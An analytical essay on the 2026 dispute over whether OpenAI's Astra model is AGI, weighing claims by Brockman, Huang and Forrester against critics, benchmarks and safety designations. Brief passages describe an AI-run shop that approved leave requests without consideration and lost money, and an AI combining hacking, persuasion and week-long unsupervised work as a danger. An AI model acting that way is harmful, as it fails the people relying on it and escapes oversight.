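Forrester wrote its criteria 13 months earlier, which protected it from the suspicion that it had fitted them to Astra. But the criteria are lenient. Software at the first stage works "within a specific domain under close supervision", which is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires it to act autonomously across domains. A system can thus be competent AGI on Forrester's scale without being very general. The tool-building evidence probably comes from a separate experiment in which, according to ARC Prize, Astra could run its own code in a sandbox. Forrester also sells the report that contains the definition, and it ended its verdict by inviting clients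 to book a guidance session.

Gary Marcus responded to Huang within hours. Forrester quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus has a stake too, as a well-known skeptic with a public bet on the subject, but someone who thought Astra was AGI could make the same objection.

Huang could have used a definition that Marcus had helped develop. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) starts from a psychological theory that divides human intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning, memory and visual processing. It gives ten of these equal weight and sets 100 percent at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored about 27 percent and GPT-5 about 57 percent. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories, and a model with that weakness could score at most 90 percent overall.

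Two Australian academics were also doubtful. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. He is confident that people will find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" at which it fails. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that the definition in OpenAI's Charter involves a value judgment about which work counts as economically valuable. OpenAI's other definition, systems "generally smarter than humans", doesn't specify which humans or at what. She does not believe Astra is AGI, because there is no definition stable enough to judge it by. But without such a definition, nobody can show that Astra isn't AGI either, so her argument is a better reason to leave the question undecided than to answer no. Neither academic has an obvious financial interest.

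Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI and leads a foundation that hopes to build it, had used Astra. He told Musser that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. His comparison sets a high bar, because he is an accomplished researcher and a system that could do everything he can would easily meet most definitions of AGI.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported in October that independent researchers and benchmark designers attributed Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimization. That explanation doesn't fit Astra's best-known result well, a score of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, because the harness used general memory settings rather than instructions written for the games.

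Nobody seems to have surveyed researchers about Astra, though that would be the natural way to check Brockman's remark about most people's threshold. The closest survey is in a 2025 report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 percent of 475 respondents, mostly academics, thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They were predicting what a method would achieve before Astra existed, and many may have changed their minds since.

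### The missing parts of the adjudication

| Part | Brockman | Huang | Forrester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | An "AGI era", which Astra or a neighboring model began | AGI has arrived with Astra | Astra is "competent" AGI |
| Criterion | None stated | None stated | Three abilities, written down in August 2025 |
| Evidence | OpenAI's test results and Astra's use of computers | The launch and the number of chips | Mainly Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 |
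| Judge | Each reader | Huang | Forrester |
| Consequence | None under any known contract | None | Forrester urges clients to change their plans |
| Appeal | None | None | None |

The missing criterion was the most serious problem, because without it nobody could tell which evidence was relevant. Franzen connected the launch with the Charter's definition, which concerns economically valuable work. OpenAI has a test of something close to that, GDPval, in which experts blindly compare a model's work with a professional's on tasks from 44 occupations. But OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra, according to EconoTimes. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* also says the omission made it harder to tell how much Astra proved.

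Astra might well have scored highly on GDPval. In December 2025 OpenAI had reported that a much earlier model, GPT-5.2, equaled or beat professionals on about 71 percent of its tasks. But even a perfect score wouldn't have shown that Astra met the Charter's "highly autonomous" criterion, because GDPval gives the model a well-specified assignment and grades the result. A long trial in a real job would be better evidence. 虎嗅网 describes an AI-run shop in San Francisco that fell behind on the rent, approved leave requests without considering them and lost $62,000 in its first four months. One shop proves little, especially since many new shops lose money, but this one tested long-term autonomy, which the launch benchmarks mostly didn't.

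According to The Next Web, OpenAI also revised five of its published metrics after the launch. Corrections are welcome, but a panel would need to set a deadline for changes to the developer's submission.

A stated criterion would have had to apply to other companies' models as well. TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra trailed several Claude models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, and on a broad index of ability. If those tests had been the criterion, Anthropic would have had a better claim to AGI than OpenAI, though it didn't make one. The strongest evidence for Astra was its ability to learn unfamiliar games and use a computer. Those abilities are reasonable to emphasize, but OpenAI had an obvious interest in emphasizing them because they favored its model.

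### Disagreements about Astra and about the word

Much of the argument over whether Astra was AGI was about how to interpret its behavior. Forrester and 虎嗅网 both observed that Astra loses what it learns while solving an unfamiliar game. In some games it invented its own notation and then discarded it. Forrester counted this as self-learning and answered yes, while 虎嗅网 counted it as a failure to accumulate knowledge and answered no. Because they already agreed on what Astra retained, another experiment on its memory wouldn't have brought them closer.

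In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) looked at much the same evidence and chose a third answer, "proto-AGI". He read Brockman's remark as a historical claim. Astra may have begun an era, as the first smartphone did without having every feature of today's phones. Such a claim is almost impossible to refute in the year someone makes it. Bauschard writes about AI in education and was about to speak on preparing students for the AGI era.

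Other disagreements, including those about Walsh's prediction and about reliability, were factual, and researchers could settle them. 虎嗅网 reports that Astra could work independently on tasks that take about 12 hours with a 50 percent success rate, but only on tasks of about 70 minutes with an 80 percent success rate. It would therefore succeed on an eight-hour task between 50 and 80 percent of the time. Researchers could find out whether that outperforms people by measuring how often people fail at the same tasks. By November, METR had found that the best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time, on a newer and harder set, so an answer from September would already need revising.

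Asking each judge what result would change their mind is one way to separate the two kinds of disagreement. Walsh would have to concede if a thorough search found no childish failures. Johnson would first need a definition. Agüera y Arcas had already judged language models to be general in 2023, and no score of Astra's could change how general they were then.

虎嗅网 argues that the disagreement proves AGI hasn't arrived, because the debate would end if it had. This argument holds only for the strictest definition in use. A system can meet a looser definition years before the last skeptic is convinced, and people who then say AGI has arrived are right by that definition.

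### Whether anyone needs an arbiter

Marcus's complaint about corporate fiat is the best reason to want an arbiter. When nobody has the authority to decide whether AGI has arrived, the people with the largest audiences answer first. In September 2026, those people were an executive who was preparing to sell shares and another who sells chips. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* said Brockman might be right but called his phrase "a claim with a commercial context". Siegler expected every headline to repeat the phrase and feed the public backlash against AI.

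There is little evidence that these claims have done harm. Investors didn't react much, and no known contract paid out. A more plausible harm is that a business hears "AGI is here" and stops checking the software's work. Forrester's first stage assumes close supervision, but a manager who reads only the headline wouldn't know that. An arbiter's ruling might not help that manager either, since "Astra is AGI under the Charter" is no more useful for deciding what to check.

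Bauschard argues against waiting for any ruling, because a system can make schools' assumptions obsolete before it satisfies every philosopher. A teacher deciding whether to set take-home essays needs to know whether AI can write them. 虎嗅网 cites a finding that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than expected. A government can likewise respond to that without deciding whether Astra is generally intelligent.

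Safety decisions already rely on defined capability levels. Fried reported that Astra was the first model OpenAI designated as Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing and limited the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Unlike the phrase "the AGI era," the designation had a written criterion and practical consequences. An official ruling that Astra was AGI would not have helped decide who could use it to look for security flaws.

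Judging capabilities one at a time still leaves the question of who judges, though. On the same Sunday that Huang posted, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). That goal is much narrower than AGI, but interns vary in ability, and OpenAI both set the goal and decided that it had met it. Constantin observed that OpenAI's own classification was also the binding one for the Critical designation, and that no authority in the United States or Europe had cleared the model.

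A list of separate capabilities can also miss what they do in combination. An AI that is fairly good at hacking, persuading people and working unsupervised for a week might be dangerous without reaching the top level in any of them. General ability matters for this reason, but a regulator could test it directly, using long tasks that combine several capabilities, without deciding whether the system is AGI.

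For most purposes, the opponents of an arbiter have the better argument. In September, people needed somebody to ask promptly which definition of AGI Brockman and Huang meant and which tests Astra had taken. The AGI Society, which had no power to rule on the claims, did that within a week.

Events since then have mostly supported this. OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Live Science, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for automated AI research and then paused the general release of new advanced models. None of these decisions is known to have depended on whether AGI had arrived. As of December 5, OpenAI had made no formal declaration, and no court, regulator or panel had ruled on the claims.

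The exception is OpenAI's Charter, which still commits the company to stop competing with a suitable project that comes close to building AGI first. Because this commitment is worded in terms of AGI, nobody outside OpenAI can establish when it applies if AGI is a "spiritual concept".
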